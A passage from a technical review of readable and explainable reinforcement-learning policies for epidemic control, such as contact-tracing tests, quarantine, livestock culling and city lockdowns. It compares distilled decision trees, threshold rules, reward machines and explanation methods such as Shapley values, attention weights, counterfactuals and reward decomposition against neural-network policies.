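| α2 | α3 | Tree depth | Tree | Network | Symptom rule | CDC guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 4 | −103.2 | −88.9 | −113.6 | −203.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 4 | −105.0 | −105.2 | −113.6 | −213.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 4 | −97.5 | −112.8 | −113.6 | −228.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 4 | −91.1 | −94.6 | −134.3 | −235.4 |
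| 0.1 | 0.1 | 4 | −121.9 | −109.5 | −134.3 | −246.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 | −143.3 | −116.4 | −134.3 | −277.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 10 | −127.4 | −102.2 | −158.4 | −310.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 | −131.5 | −124.9 | −158.4 | −330.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 | −161.2 | −133.4 | −158.4 | −344.1 |

The tree matched or beat the network in three settings and did worse in six, sometimes by more than 25 points. In two of the three good results, the difference is too small to be conclusive with 30 clusters. In the third, the tree clearly did better, scoring −97.5 against −112.8, but in that setting the network had done worse than even a version of itself that could not order tests. Peng and colleagues also fitted trees in ten runs per setting and kept the best. They do not say whether they chose it using the same clusters as for the reported scores; doing so would slightly inflate the trees' scores.

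But better small trees must exist. The tree for α2 = 0.05 and α3 = 0.2 scored −97.5. The same tree could only score higher if tests cost less, so it would have beaten the tree made for the cheapest tests, which scored −103.2. At α2 = 0.1 and α3 = 0.2, the symptom rule, equivalent to a tree with a single question, beat the distilled tree by 9 points. The fitting program didn't find this rule because it optimized for agreement with the network rather than for a high score.

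The choice of facts may also have lowered the trees' scores. None of the eight listed facts records how many tests in the cluster came back negative. A cluster with five negative results therefore looks the same as one with no tests, although one colleague's negative result can be enough to bring the other contacts below the quarantine threshold.

Both readable benchmarks scored worse than the network in all nine settings, though the symptom rule was less than a point behind at α2 = 0.05 and α3 = 0.2. Peng and colleagues report the network's largest gain as 27 percent in the abstract and discussion but 35 percent in the results. Their table supports 35 percent, at α2 = 0.2 and α3 = 0.01, where the symptom rule scored −158.4 and the network −102.2. The tree achieved a little over half of that gain. Much of the network's lead comes from the separate infection estimator, since a version trained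 without it scored worse than the symptom rule in every setting.

The CDC guideline scored far below the symptom rule in every setting, and in four settings it scored below a policy of quarantining nobody (−249.3). Each contact spent an average of 7.3 needless days in quarantine under the guideline, compared with 0.2 under the symptom rule, while infectious days outside quarantine fell only from 1.41 to 1.27. The guideline would therefore outscore the symptom rule only if α2 were below about 0.02, which means accepting some 50 needless days in quarantine to prevent one infectious day outside it. The CDC did not write its guideline to maximise this score, so the result reflects the choice of weights as much as the guideline itself. The exact gap is also uncertain because, at α2 = α3 = 0.1, the components that Peng and colleagues report for the guideline add up to about −210, but their table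 gives −246.

For the network, the same breakdown gives 0.46 infectious days at large, 4.2 needless quarantine days and 1.55 tests per contact. Peng and colleagues do not publish this breakdown for the trees. An official therefore can't tell whether a tree's poor score comes from leaving infectious people at large or keeping healthy people in quarantine, and in a public inquiry that difference would matter more than the score. All these figures assume that people follow instructions. Peng and colleagues note that reductions in transmission were much smaller in an earlier model where some people dropped out of quarantine and others isolated without instruction.

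### Could a tracer use the printed tree?

Peng and colleagues print two trees, both for α2 = 0.1. The one made for nearly free tests (α3 = 0.01) scored −91.1, the best result of any tree. It has a depth of four, so a tracer starts at the top, goes left for yes and right for no, and reaches an action after at most four questions. The tree can have at most 16 leaves, which is also the limit that *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets to keep its trees readable.

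A tracer could probably use the distilled tree during a phone call. It requires facts from both the contact and the cluster's records, so the tracer would need access to those records, and somebody would have to keep the counts of symptoms and positive tests up to date. Contacts could apply the CDC guideline to themselves, because even drawn as a tree it depends only on a person's own symptoms and test.

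With the sheet, the tracer could also explain the action to the contact. The answers along the path are the whole reason for the action, and they can be checked. The sheet doesn't show why a cut-off falls at one number of days instead of another, because those numbers come from the network's behavior.

A shortage of tests is harder to handle. The tree assigns an action to each contact separately, so if it recommends 60 tests and the clinic has 40, the tracer has no guidance on whom to drop. Peng and Perrault built their later system to solve this by ranking contacts, but a ranking is difficult to distill because a tree with 16 leaves can produce at most 16 different values, so dozens of contacts would tie. Each tree also fits only one setting, so an agency would need a new sheet whenever α2 or the cost of a test changed.

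Peng and colleagues report that shallow trees were "poor and unstable" in some settings, and for α2 = 0.2 they used trees with a depth of ten. Such a tree can have 1,023 questions, which would fill about 34 pages at 30 questions to a page. A tracer would answer only ten of them for any one contact, but an epidemiologist approving the policy would have to review up to 1,024 outcomes. Even at that size, the trees performed worse than the network in all three settings. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not constrain the form of the tree, which makes the results less interpretable, but they believe that strong, readable policies exist and are worth looking for.

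Distillation has worked well for at least one livestock disease. *A modelling framework based on MDP to coordinate farmers' disease control decisions* describes a policy for offering farmers incentives to control the disease in their region. The computed policy was very complex, but a tree with eight rules reproduced it with fewer than 0.04 percent of actions misclassified, and the costs and number of virus-free herds over time stayed close to the original. One rule covered most situations. The policy worked from counts of herds in a few disease categories, so there was a simple pattern to find. Distillation has little to offer when there is no such pattern, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree performs poorly when it is a poor fit for the policy it imitates.

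### Pruning, regions and trees trained directly

Researchers have since tried several ways to get smaller or better rules, but they tested these methods on standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft, not on outbreaks. The control tasks usually give the program all the relevant facts, whereas an outbreak policy has to infer who is infected.

One approach is to grow a large decision tree and cut it back. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, started with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Their most successful method removes the parts the policy uses least, reruns the policy, and keeps the cut only if the reward stays above a limit. On one version of the landing task, the full tree earned about 90 percent of the network's reward and a tree with 32 leaves earned 78 percent. A tree with 126 leaves earned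 only 62 percent, despite being larger than the 32-leaf tree, and scores varied a great deal from one landing to the next.

For outbreaks, the check on reward would need care because the branch for a highly infectious source would rarely be used. Only about 11 percent of clusters have such a source, so a test on 30 clusters would include about three, too few to show reliably that the branch was worth keeping. Ringer and Tokic measured readability by counting leaves and did not test the trees on people. They accept that a larger tree with clear questions may be easier to read than a smaller one.

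Instead of using a tree, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) divide all possible situations into regions, each with a reference point and a simple linear formula (*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*). The program chooses an action by applying the formula of the nearest reference point. On a task where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, about six formulas scored 90.8 points, against 93.7 for the network. A two-legged walking robot needed about 117 formulas, and its score still dropped from 313 points to 226. The formulas are short, but Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that the borders between regions may be too complex to give any insight. Someone tracing a decision on paper would also have to calculate the distance to every reference point, which is impractical.

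The facts a decision tree uses can matter as much as the method for building it. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) built trees to copy networks that steer groups of drones. Trees that used the drones' raw observations agreed with the networks 78.2 percent of the time. With 50 specially designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, agreement rose to 97.9 percent, but those trees had roughly 1,800 to 4,200 questions each. Farooq and Iqbal wanted to verify safety by computer. They confirmed separately that results such as the collision rate also held for the original networks, which high agreement alone would not have guaranteed.

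Training a tree by RL from the beginning removes the question of fidelity, because the tree a person reads is the policy itself rather than a copy. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, trained trees that averaged about 50 nodes. On the landing task, their tree scored −57, compared with −197 and −150 for distilled trees with depths of five and eight. The neural network scored 241, so the tree was the best readable policy but a poor substitute for the network. On pole balancing, the tree matched the network's perfect 500, and in one grid world where the agent had to avoid lava, it scored 0.95 against the network's 0.76. Marton and colleagues think that trees suit problems made up of categories better than problems of physical motion. The facts in a tracer's file are mostly counts and yes-or-no answers,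 which is mildly encouraging, but nobody in these studies tried the method on them.

Marton and colleagues' most useful result for a health agency may be a fault they found by reading a trained tree. In another grid world, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree solved it every time, but its questions were about keeping an empty space on the left and avoiding lava, and none were about the goal. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the policy got stuck. Neural networks failed in the same way, but their perfect training scores had not revealed the problem. A tree retrained with random positions included questions about the goal and solved the task. An outbreak policy could learn a similar shortcut, since every cluster in Peng and colleagues' simulator has its first intervention on day 3. If a tree relied on that delay, an epidemiologist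 could find the question about days since exposure and ask what happens when tracing starts on day 6.

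## Can a policy be made readable or predictable from the start?

Restricting a policy to a small decision tree before training is one way to make it readable from the start. Designers of outbreak policies have mostly chosen other restrictions. Some limit the policy's inputs until the whole policy fits on a page. Others fix the form of the rule and let a program find its numerical values. Designers can also keep the neural network but train it to respond predictably, so that an official can at least foresee what it will do when tests become scarce.

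### A policy drawn as a map

In *Context matters*, Probert, Lakkur and colleagues (2019) produced a readable policy for foot-and-mouth disease, a viral disease of livestock. Their simulator, based on the 2001 outbreak in the UK, contains 4,001 farms with 500 cattle each. The virus spreads unnoticed for 12 days, and for the next 7 days managers cull only infected farms. They then decide once whether to cull or vaccinate the cattle on all farms within 3 km of an infected one. The vaccine takes a week to work. Culling has no such delay, but it must pause whenever the number of carcasses awaiting disposal reaches a limit.

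Probert and colleagues described each outbreak with two numbers, the count of infected farms and the area the outbreak covers, instead of the status of every farm. The count can rise and fall but the area only grows, so together they help to distinguish an early outbreak from a late one. Across 100,000 simulated outbreaks, a program without a neural network learned which control measure led to the shorter outbreak for each combination of the two numbers. The result is a map with one number on each axis and the better control measure marked at every point.

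The map changes with the carcass limit:

- At 12,000 carcasses or fewer, vaccination is better almost everywhere.
- At 18,000 or more, culling is better almost everywhere.
- Between those limits, the better measure depends on the count and the area.

When the limit is very strict or very generous, an official hardly needs the map, because one instruction covers nearly every case. For limits in between, the map is easier to follow than its description in words. For example, Probert and colleagues write that culling suits outbreaks with few infected farms relative to their area. They call these outbreaks densely clustered, although few farms spread over a large area would normally count as sparse.

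Outbreaks managed with the map were 2.6 days shorter on average than those under a fixed choice of culling or vaccination. The average gain is small because culling and vaccination perform about equally well over much of the map and differ greatly only in rare, extreme outbreaks. All the training outbreaks started from the same four farms. When Probert and colleagues started outbreaks at random farms instead, the map did no better than the fixed choices. A reader could not have discovered this from the map, which does not show where the training outbreaks began.

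### What two numbers leave out

Probert and colleagues also trained neural networks that received a picture of the whole landscape. In the smallest version, with 30 farms, managers could cull one farm a day. Each farm could be in one of three states, so a table with a value for every possible cull in every situation would have 3³⁰ × 30 cells, or about 6.2 × 10¹⁵. Reading the table at one cell per second would take almost 200 million years. The network estimated the values instead, and it scored better on average than culling only infected farms or culling the farms nearest to them.

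More information did not always lead to better decisions. With 120 farms, training took two weeks, and the best network did no better than culling only on infected farms.

A third landscape had two groups of farms connected by two "bridge" farms, with all the first infections in one group. The network learned to cull both bridge farms early, and in 2,000 test outbreaks the virus never reached the second group. Probert and colleagues could sum up this strategy in a sentence after watching the network, but the two-number map cannot represent it. Two outbreaks with the same count and area occupy the same point on the map, even if only one is about to spread through a bridge farm to the second group. The map chooses one measure for a whole region while the network chooses individual farms, and Probert and colleagues did not test both on the same problem, so these results are not a direct comparison.

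An official would not fully know even the two numbers, because the area includes infected farms that show no signs yet. The simulator records these farms, but the official would have to estimate them. Probert and colleagues acknowledge that a summary may fail to improve results, and that choosing one requires careful thought and expert advice.

### Thresholds found by search

For restrictions on a whole city, a natural summary is the number of infectious people. Wan, Zhang and Song (2020), in *Multi-Objective Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control*, studied three levels of restriction in six Chinese cities: few or no official measures, a public health emergency response, and strict closed-off management. Their readable policy always has this form:

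- Level 1 if I < λ₂
- Level 2 if λ₂ ≤ I < λ₃
- Level 3 if I ≥ λ₃

Here, I is the number of infectious people. A program finds the thresholds λ₂ and λ₃ by trying many pairs and simulating the rest of the epidemic 100 times for each. Each simulation's score is the number of new infections plus a weight times the economic loss. The program keeps the pair with the lowest average score, then searches more finely around it.

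Wan and colleagues compared these rules with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, in simulations from day 12 to day 120 of the epidemic. They report that the network was "slightly better" in some cases and that the overall difference was not large. They plot the costs of both but do not give a figure for the difference.

The network also received the date and the numbers of people still susceptible and already removed from the epidemic, while the threshold rule used only I, the number of infectious people. Almost everyone in these cities was still susceptible, so these counts probably helped little. The gap between the network and the rule could be wider where many people are immune, because the same number of infectious people would then cause fewer new infections.

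The program partly compensates by repeating its search every week with the latest data, but this makes the policy less predictable. A mayor can read today's thresholds and explain today's decision, but can't announce in March which number will trigger a lockdown in May. The number compared with the thresholds is also an estimate. Wan and colleagues assume that infectious people are confirmed and isolated after nine days on average, so the program has to simulate how many cases will soon be confirmed.

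They also tested thresholds chosen by hand, such as imposing the strictest level whenever the previous day's new cases exceeded a set number between 5 and 50. The policies found by search generally did better, so searching improved the results without making the rule harder to read. For a simulated disease as mild as the 2009 H1N1 influenza, some hand-set rules did almost as well.

### A network that should test less when tests cost more

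Peng and Perrault left their scoring network's form unrestricted but constrained how it responds to the price of a test. Ordinary training doesn't stop a network from recommending more tests at a higher price, and in one version the average number of tests in clusters of ten rose temporarily when the price reached 0.04. An official would find such an increase hard to defend, and it would undermine the system, which raises the cost multiplier to reduce demand.

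They therefore added a penalty to the quantity that training tries to make small:

total loss = L_TD + λ · L_grad

L_grad = average of [max(0, ∂Q(o, a)/∂α3 − g)]²

L_TD measures how far the network's Q-values are from the corrected values. In the second line, o is the information about a contact, a is either "test" or "no test", and α3 is the price of a test. The slope ∂Q/∂α3 is the rate at which the Q-value changes as the price rises. Its target, g, is negative, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

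If g is −1, a slope of −1.5 is steep enough and adds no penalty. A slope of −0.2 misses the target by 0.8 and adds a penalty of 0.64, while a slope of +0.5 misses it by 1.5 and adds 2.25. Training therefore pushes hardest against Q-values that rise with the price.

The penalty encourages this behavior but doesn't guarantee it. Training minimizes the sum of both terms, so some penalty can remain if it allows a smaller error. The average also covers only situations that came up in training.

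Another gap is that the penalty applies to each Q-value separately, while the choice of whom to test depends on the difference between two of them. Suppose that at a price of 0.05 a contact has a Q-value of −0.50 for testing and −0.49 for not testing. The marginal test value is −0.01, so the contact is not tested. If the slopes with respect to price are −1 and −2, which both meet the target, the Q-values at a price of 0.07 are −0.52 and −0.53. The marginal test value is now +0.01, so the contact can get a test because the price rose.

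Such a reversal is sometimes correct. If testing someone today is likely to save two tests next week, a higher price per test is a reason to test today. Under an optimal policy, a higher price cannot raise the expected total number of tests, but it can raise the number on a particular day. A guarantee against such reversals for every contact would therefore be too strict.

With the penalty, the average number of tests fell steadily as the price rose for every cluster size Peng and Perrault tried. They compared numbers of tests but not scores, so the results do not show whether the penalty made decisions better or worse. They describe this kind of consistency as important for trustworthy AI in healthcare, but they did not measure trust.

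Because the price is an input, one network can work at any price. Peng and Perrault compared this adjustable network with four others, each trained for a single price. The scores are per contact, and higher scores are better.

| Price of a test | Network trained for that price | Adjustable network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.23 | −0.25 |
| 0.05 | −0.33 | −0.34 |
| 0.08 | −0.42 | −0.41 |
| 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.47 |

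The reported margins of error are between 0.02 and 0.04, so neither type of network is clearly better. In principle, a network trained for one price should do at least as well at that price as one trained for many, so the adjustable network's better score at a price of 0.10 is probably due to chance in training. An agency loses little by using the adjustable network, and officials can use it to see how testing would change if the price doubled, without training another network.

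### A goal written in stages

Predictability can also come from the reward. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020) point out that RL methods usually treat the reward as a black box, even though a person normally had to program it. A reward machine writes the reward out as a set of stages, with rules for moving between them and points for each move. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program that has to collect coffee and then go to an office. The program's position alone cannot determine the reward, because arriving at the office counts only after a visit to the coffee machine. A stage meaning "has coffee" records that visit.

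In *Decentralized Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Reward Machines*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2021) wrote a reward machine for COVID-19 in Italy's 20 regions. Each day for four weeks, a region chooses no restrictions, social distancing, limits on travel between regions, or a lockdown. A region is in a severe situation when its estimated need for intensive care reaches half of the available beds. The goal is to avoid two consecutive severe weeks and two consecutive weeks of lockdown.

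Every Monday, the machine checks whether the region was severe on none, some or all of the past seven days, and does the same for lockdown. The nine possible combinations are nine of its stages. Seven more represent failure, and the last marks the end of the four weeks, which makes 17. A week with no severe days and no lockdown earns 400 points. Most other weeks earn

200 − 250v − 50l

where v is 0, 0.5 or 1 for none, some or all days severe, and l does the same for lockdown. A region that enters a failure stage loses at least 300 points, then 600 at every later step. An official can see at once that a fully severe week costs five times as much as a full week of lockdown, and can argue about whether it should.

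An epidemiologist could also find faults in the machine by hand, before any training. It checks each calendar week separately, so a region could be severe for 19 days in a row, from a Tuesday to a Saturday, without failing. A region could also lock down six days a week and never fail, losing only 25 points a week. In the published table of moves, a second consecutive week of full lockdown with no severe days mistakenly leads both to failure and back to the same stage. Hu and colleagues' description makes clear that they intended failure.

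Bolshov and Chumachenko say reward machines make a program's internal decision-making more transparent. That claim is too strong, because the policy itself is still a neural network. The reward machine's stage shows that a region is one bad week away from failure, but not why the network chose travel limits instead of a lockdown.

Stages also have to be observable. According to Parac and colleagues, most methods for learning a reward machine from experience assume that the program detects every event perfectly, and detection errors lead to incorrect machines. Hospital patient counts are fairly reliable, but infection can't be observed directly. At the test accuracy assumed in Peng and Perrault's simulator, a machine that moved contacts to a "cleared" stage after one negative test would wrongly clear 29 percent of the infected people tested. Parac and colleagues' own method keeps a probability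 for each stage, and in simulated tasks with unreliable detection it performed about as well as methods given a handwritten machine. An official using it would have to interpret a set of probabilities instead of one named stage.

### Does readability cost performance?

Wan and colleagues describe their network as an option for when interpretability "can be traded off for global optimality". This reasoning is sound, because if a network can represent every threshold rule and many other policies, the best possible network must score at least as high as the best threshold rule. But training doesn't always find the best possible network. Probert and colleagues' network for 120 farms only matched a simple rule, and one of the trees copied from a trained network scored higher than the network did. Researchers therefore have to measure how much performance a readable policy loses in each case.

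Wan and colleagues' thresholds nearly matched a network, while Hu and colleagues' network easily beat a readable rule. That rule imposed a lockdown when the need for intensive care reached half of the available beds and lifted it when the need fell to a fifth. Thirteen of the 20 regions failed under the rule, compared with one under the network. However, Hu and colleagues' comparison was less fair to the readable rule. Wan and colleagues searched for thresholds that did well on the same score they used for the comparison, whereas Hu and colleagues took their rule from an earlier study. Their rule also had no limit on how long a lockdown could last, although a long lockdown counted as failure. Better thresholds might have avoided some of the 13 failures.

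Three of the methods in Peng and Perrault's experiments can be compared more closely because they use the same scoring network and differ only in how they set the penalty for using a test. With 20 clusters and 40 tests a day, a constant penalty scored −0.65, and searching each day for a penalty that brings demand down to the supply scored −0.64. The learned controller, whose choices are much harder to explain, scored −0.57.

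Handling shortages well cannot explain all of that lead. With 400 tests a day, the controller still scored −0.63 against −0.68 for both alternatives. Contacts took about four tests each in that setting, or roughly 60 a day in total even if all 20 clusters were active at once. Shortages should therefore have been rare, and the cost multiplier matters only during shortages. Peng and Perrault do not explain the remaining difference.

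Peng and Perrault did not compare the neural network with a readable rule for choosing which contacts to test. Every method they tested either ranks contacts with the network or picks them at random. With 40 tests a day, random selection combined with the quarantine threshold scored −1.11, far below the controller's −0.57, but it left contacts infectious outside quarantine for almost the same time (0.33 days each, compared with 0.30). More than four-fifths of the gap in scores came from the cost of tests, because random selection used about 12.5 tests per contact and the controller used 3.4. A readable rule could avoid much of that waste, for example by testing only people whose infection probability is close to the quarantine threshold.

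## What can an explanation of the network itself show?

An agency can leave the decisions with the neural network and add a post-hoc explanation, as a sentence or a chart, beside each name on the tracer's list. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed 238 papers that explain RL policies or make them readable. Only 55 compared their explanations with those of another method, and only 55 tested them on people, so there is little evidence on which method to choose. The methods also explain different things about the network, and a tracer who confuses them can draw a wrong conclusion from a correct explanation.

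### Credit for each fact

Feature attribution divides a network's output among its inputs, usually with a method from game theory called the Shapley value, which measures how much each player contributes to a joint result. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament of 100 seats, in which two parties hold 49 each and a third holds 2. Any two parties can pass a law together but none can alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third despite the difference in size.

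To explain a network, the inputs take the place of the parties. The Shapley value of a fact is the average change in the output when that fact becomes known, taken over every order in which the facts could become known. Suppose an infection estimator gives these probabilities for a woman with a cough and a colleague who tested positive (the numbers are invented):

| Facts known | Infection probability |
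|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Her cough | 0.40 |
| Her colleague's positive test | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.80 |

The cough adds 0.30 if it is counted first and 0.20 if it is counted second, an average of 0.25. The colleague's test adds 0.50 if counted first and 0.40 if counted second, an average of 0.45. The two averages add up to the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.80. The tracer would read that the cough added 25 percentage points to the woman's estimated chance of infection and her colleague's test added 45.

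Two facts give four combinations to check. The 16 inputs of Peng and Perrault's scoring network give 65,536, and the 270 table entries behind each contact's infection probability give about 10⁸¹. SHAP, the most common tool for this job, therefore estimates Shapley values from a sample of combinations.

A harder problem is how to treat a fact as unknown, because a network cannot run with an input missing. One option is to fill the gap with values taken at random from other cases. This can produce impossible cases, such as a contact who took no test yesterday but has a positive result from that day, and the network's output for such a case means very little. The other option is to average only over cases that match the known facts. Facts that the network never uses can then receive credit because they often occur with facts it does use. Beechey and colleagues mostly use the second option, but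 say that users must understand the assumption to read the result correctly.

The choice can change the explanation of a single decision even when the action stays the same. In one example, a car turns right at a junction where a sign shows the direction and distance to its destination. If the car would have to guess without the direction, the direction gets all the credit for the turn. If the car could also work out the turn from the distance, the direction and the distance each get half the credit.

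The tracer also needs to know which output the credit refers to. By the one-day calculation used earlier, a test saves 0.04 points for a contact with an infection probability of 0.15 and nothing for a contact at 0.60. If a cough raised a contact's probability from 0.15 to 0.60, a correct attribution of the test score would assign the cough −0.04. A tracer who read "cough: counted against a test" would probably report a fault.

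Beechey and colleagues distinguish explanations of what a policy does from explanations of how well things turn out. Suppose a fact raises a contact's infection probability from 0.09 to 0.10, just over the quarantine threshold. That fact is the whole reason the policy quarantines the contact, but it improves the expected score for the day by only 0.01, because quarantine and freedom are almost equally good at that probability.

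### Reading the weights directly

In *Knowledge Infused Policy Gradients for Adaptive Pandemic Control*, Roy, Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied a simpler kind of attribution to a pandemic policy. They trained a small network to lock down or reopen parts of a simulated city and to increase testing. Its inputs were counts of people and places that fit a description, such as shops on the same route as an inhabited neighbourhood. To explain why the policy locked down a shop, they looked for the inputs with the largest weights. In 85 percent of test cases, the top two were the description of a shop near people's homes and the fact that the shop was open. They concluded that the policy locks down a shop only when it is open and many people meet there.

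The weights do not support such a firm conclusion. The network multiplies each weight by its input, so a weight of 2 on a yes-or-no fact adds at most 2 to the sum, while a weight of 0.5 on a count of 100 people adds 50. Roy and colleagues also left the network's hidden layer out of the analysis, reasoning that it only combines the inputs, but the way it combines them can reverse an input's effect. The version of the program they analysed also had a soft rule in favour of keeping open shops running, which may partly explain the large weight on "open".

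### Attention weights

Peng and Perrault's scoring network already contains numbers that look like an explanation. Like any transformer, it computes attention weights at each layer. These weights set how much of every other contact's information goes into the update for a given contact, and they add up to 1 for that contact. A chart could show the tracer that 80 percent of a man's attention weight fell on one colleague and 20 percent on another. The tracer might then conclude that the first colleague is the main reason for the man's place on the list.

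That reading can be wrong even in a small case. If the number stored for the first colleague is 0.1 and the number for the second is 2.0, they contribute 0.08 and 0.40, so the colleague with the smaller weight contributes five times as much. Attention weights are also never negative, so they can't show whether a colleague moved the man up or down the list. By the second layer, each colleague's numbers also contain information about the rest of the cluster, so a large weight on one person may be due to somebody else's test.

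Saulières counts 15 papers that build explanations from attention, usually by highlighting the parts of an image that the network weighted most. An outbreak policy has no image to highlight, so a tracer who wants to know whether a colleague's result mattered would do better to have someone change the result and rerun the network.

### The smallest change that alters the decision

Counterfactual explanations are based on that experiment. A program searches for a small change to the inputs that would have led to a different action, and reports it: "Had she shown no symptoms, she would not have been offered a test." People explain decisions to each other this way, and the claim is easy to check by running the network on the altered record.

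The scoring network receives the woman's symptoms and six infection probabilities that another network has computed from them. The program therefore has to alter the symptoms before the other network computes the probabilities. If it removes the cough only from the scoring network's symptom entries, the input describes a woman who never coughed but whose infection probabilities were computed as if she had.

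Programs that generate the altered case with a neural network can make more visible errors. Saulières gives an example from the video game Ms. Pac-Man, in which one method was used to show what would have made the player's character move left instead of right. It produced a screen without the character. A false contact record would be much harder to spot than a missing character.

A decision usually has several true counterfactuals, and the program has to pick one. The man who dropped from thirty-eighth to forty-eighth place would have been tested if he had been closer to the quarantine threshold, if the clinic had had ten more tests, or if no cluster had appeared at the school. An agency could choose the answer that embarrassed it least. A contact could also learn from counterfactuals about quarantine which symptom not to report.

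Saulières found only five papers that produce counterfactual states for RL policies. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) compares four methods on a simulated bike-sharing system, partly on whether the counterfactual states are realistic. It uses 100 of the 306 states that came up, chosen because the best action was worth much more than the worst. Selecting cases this way in an outbreak would leave out contacts near the quarantine threshold, whose cases are perhaps the most likely to be disputed.

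### Splitting the score into its parts

None of these methods gives the reason that an epidemiologist would probably give, which is the good a test is expected to do. Reward decomposition can, because the reward in Peng and Perrault's system is a weighted sum of three penalties. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the network's forecast splits in the same way:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + Q₃(s, a)

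Q₁ covers infectious days outside quarantine, Q₂ needless quarantine days and Q₃ the cost of tests. For each of these, subtracting the value for "no test" from the value for "test" gives one part of the marginal test value. In the invented example below, a man has a marginal test value of 0.25. The last column divides each part by its weight in the reward (1, 0.1 and 0.05), without adjusting for cluster size or the discount on later days.

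| Part of the reward | Contribution to the marginal test value | In plain units |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious days outside quarantine | +0.22 | 0.22 fewer days |
| Needless quarantine days | +0.08 | 0.8 fewer days |
| Tests | −0.05 | 1 more test |
| Total | +0.25 | |

The tracer could tell the man that a test is likely to spare the people around him some exposure, and on average saves most of a day of unnecessary quarantine. An official could also see how much the recommendation depends on a value judgement. If a needless day in quarantine counted twice as much, the second part would be 0.16 and the total 0.33. But that total would still be the value of a test under the existing policy. A policy trained with the new weight would treat other contacts differently and might give different numbers.

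The network that Peng and Perrault trained can't provide this split because it has only one output for testing a contact and one for not testing. A decomposed version would need three outputs for each action, six in all, each trained on its own part of the reward. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the general formula, in which every part is a forecast under the same policy. This condition is easy to break. If each output were trained as if future actions would be the best ones for its own part, the output for test costs would be based on a future with no further tests, while the output for infectious days would be based on one with tests for anyone who might be infected. The three outputs would then not add up to the value of any one policy.

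The extra outputs may not reduce performance much. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), a network with separate outputs earned about the same average reward in a highway-driving simulation as one with a single value for each action. This is only one comparison on one task, and the result may not hold for a policy whose margins are often 0.01 or 0.02 points.

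A designer could divide the reward further, with separate outputs for the man himself and for the rest of his cluster, to show how much of the benefit goes to other people. Saulières also describes a method that forecasts the reward at each future step, which a tracer could use to tell whether a test would help today or next week.

Even a well-designed split gives only the expected benefits of a test, not the facts about the man behind those estimates, so a tracer who knows that one of those facts is wrong cannot tell how much it matters. Errors in the estimates can also cancel out in the total. If the true values were 0.12 and 0.18 instead of 0.22 and 0.08, the total would still be 0.25 and the man would keep his place on the list, but most of the benefit would come from sparing him quarantine, which the explanation would show as the smaller benefit.

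Shortened explanations leave out more. Saulières describes the *minimal sufficient explanation*, which keeps only as many advantages as it takes to outweigh the disadvantages. Here, the 0.22 advantage from infectious days already outweighs the 0.05 disadvantage, so the short version would mention only infectious days and omit the benefit the man himself would care about most.

### Running the future twice

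A simulator can show more concretely what a test is expected to do. It simulates the coming days from the man's current situation, once with a test and once without, and compares the results. Because nobody knows whether he is infected, it has to repeat this many times, with the share of runs in which he is infected matching his estimated probability of infection.

Suppose a contact has a 9 percent probability of infection, would remain free without a test, and gets his test result at once. In 1,000 pairs of runs, he is infected in 90. The test detects about 64 of those infections and sends him home. He is healthy in the other 910 pairs, and about 9 false positives send him home unnecessarily. In the remaining 927 or so pairs, the test changes nothing for him that day.

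All of these runs are fair samples of what the simulator predicts, but a tracer who saw only one would get an impression that depended heavily on which it was. One method in Saulières's survey shows the best case, the worst case and the most probable case. For this contact, the most probable case is a wasted test, the best is an avoided outbreak and the worst might be a false positive. Without the counts beside them, the three cases would be of little use in deciding whether the test was sensible.

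*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) shows what follows from the policy's action alongside what would follow from an alternative, and combines this comparison with reward decomposition. However, few methods explain whole sequences of actions. Saulières found 13, compared with 90 that explain single actions.

The simulated future can also leave out the harm that testing is meant to prevent. Peng and colleagues' simulator fixes all infections in advance, so a what-if comparison in it would count the days a man spent among other people while infectious, but would never show him infecting a colleague.

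### Patterns across many simulated outbreaks

An agency epidemiologist may care less about one person's case than about how the policy usually behaves, which behaviour summaries are meant to show. HIGHLIGHTS, a well-known algorithm, picks out the situations where the choice of action matters most according to the policy's own Q-values, and shows each with the steps before and after it. An epidemiologist could watch twenty such episodes in an afternoon. But because the selection favours high-stakes situations, a policy that handled emergencies well but wasted tests on ordinary days would look better than it is.

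The alternative is to run the policy many times and look for patterns. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of Epidemics on Networks of Communities and Correctional Facilities* (Weyant, Lee and Goldhaber-Fiebert, 2026) takes this approach. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, incidence among US prisoners was more than five times that in the general population, and outbreaks spread in both directions between prisons and surrounding communities. The Stanford team simulated California's communities and prisons, using estimates of community infections, prison records and data on people's movements. For each community and prison, the policy set the intensity of screening to find and isolate cases, and of measures such as masks and distancing. The reward rose with the number of infections averted and fell with the cost of control.

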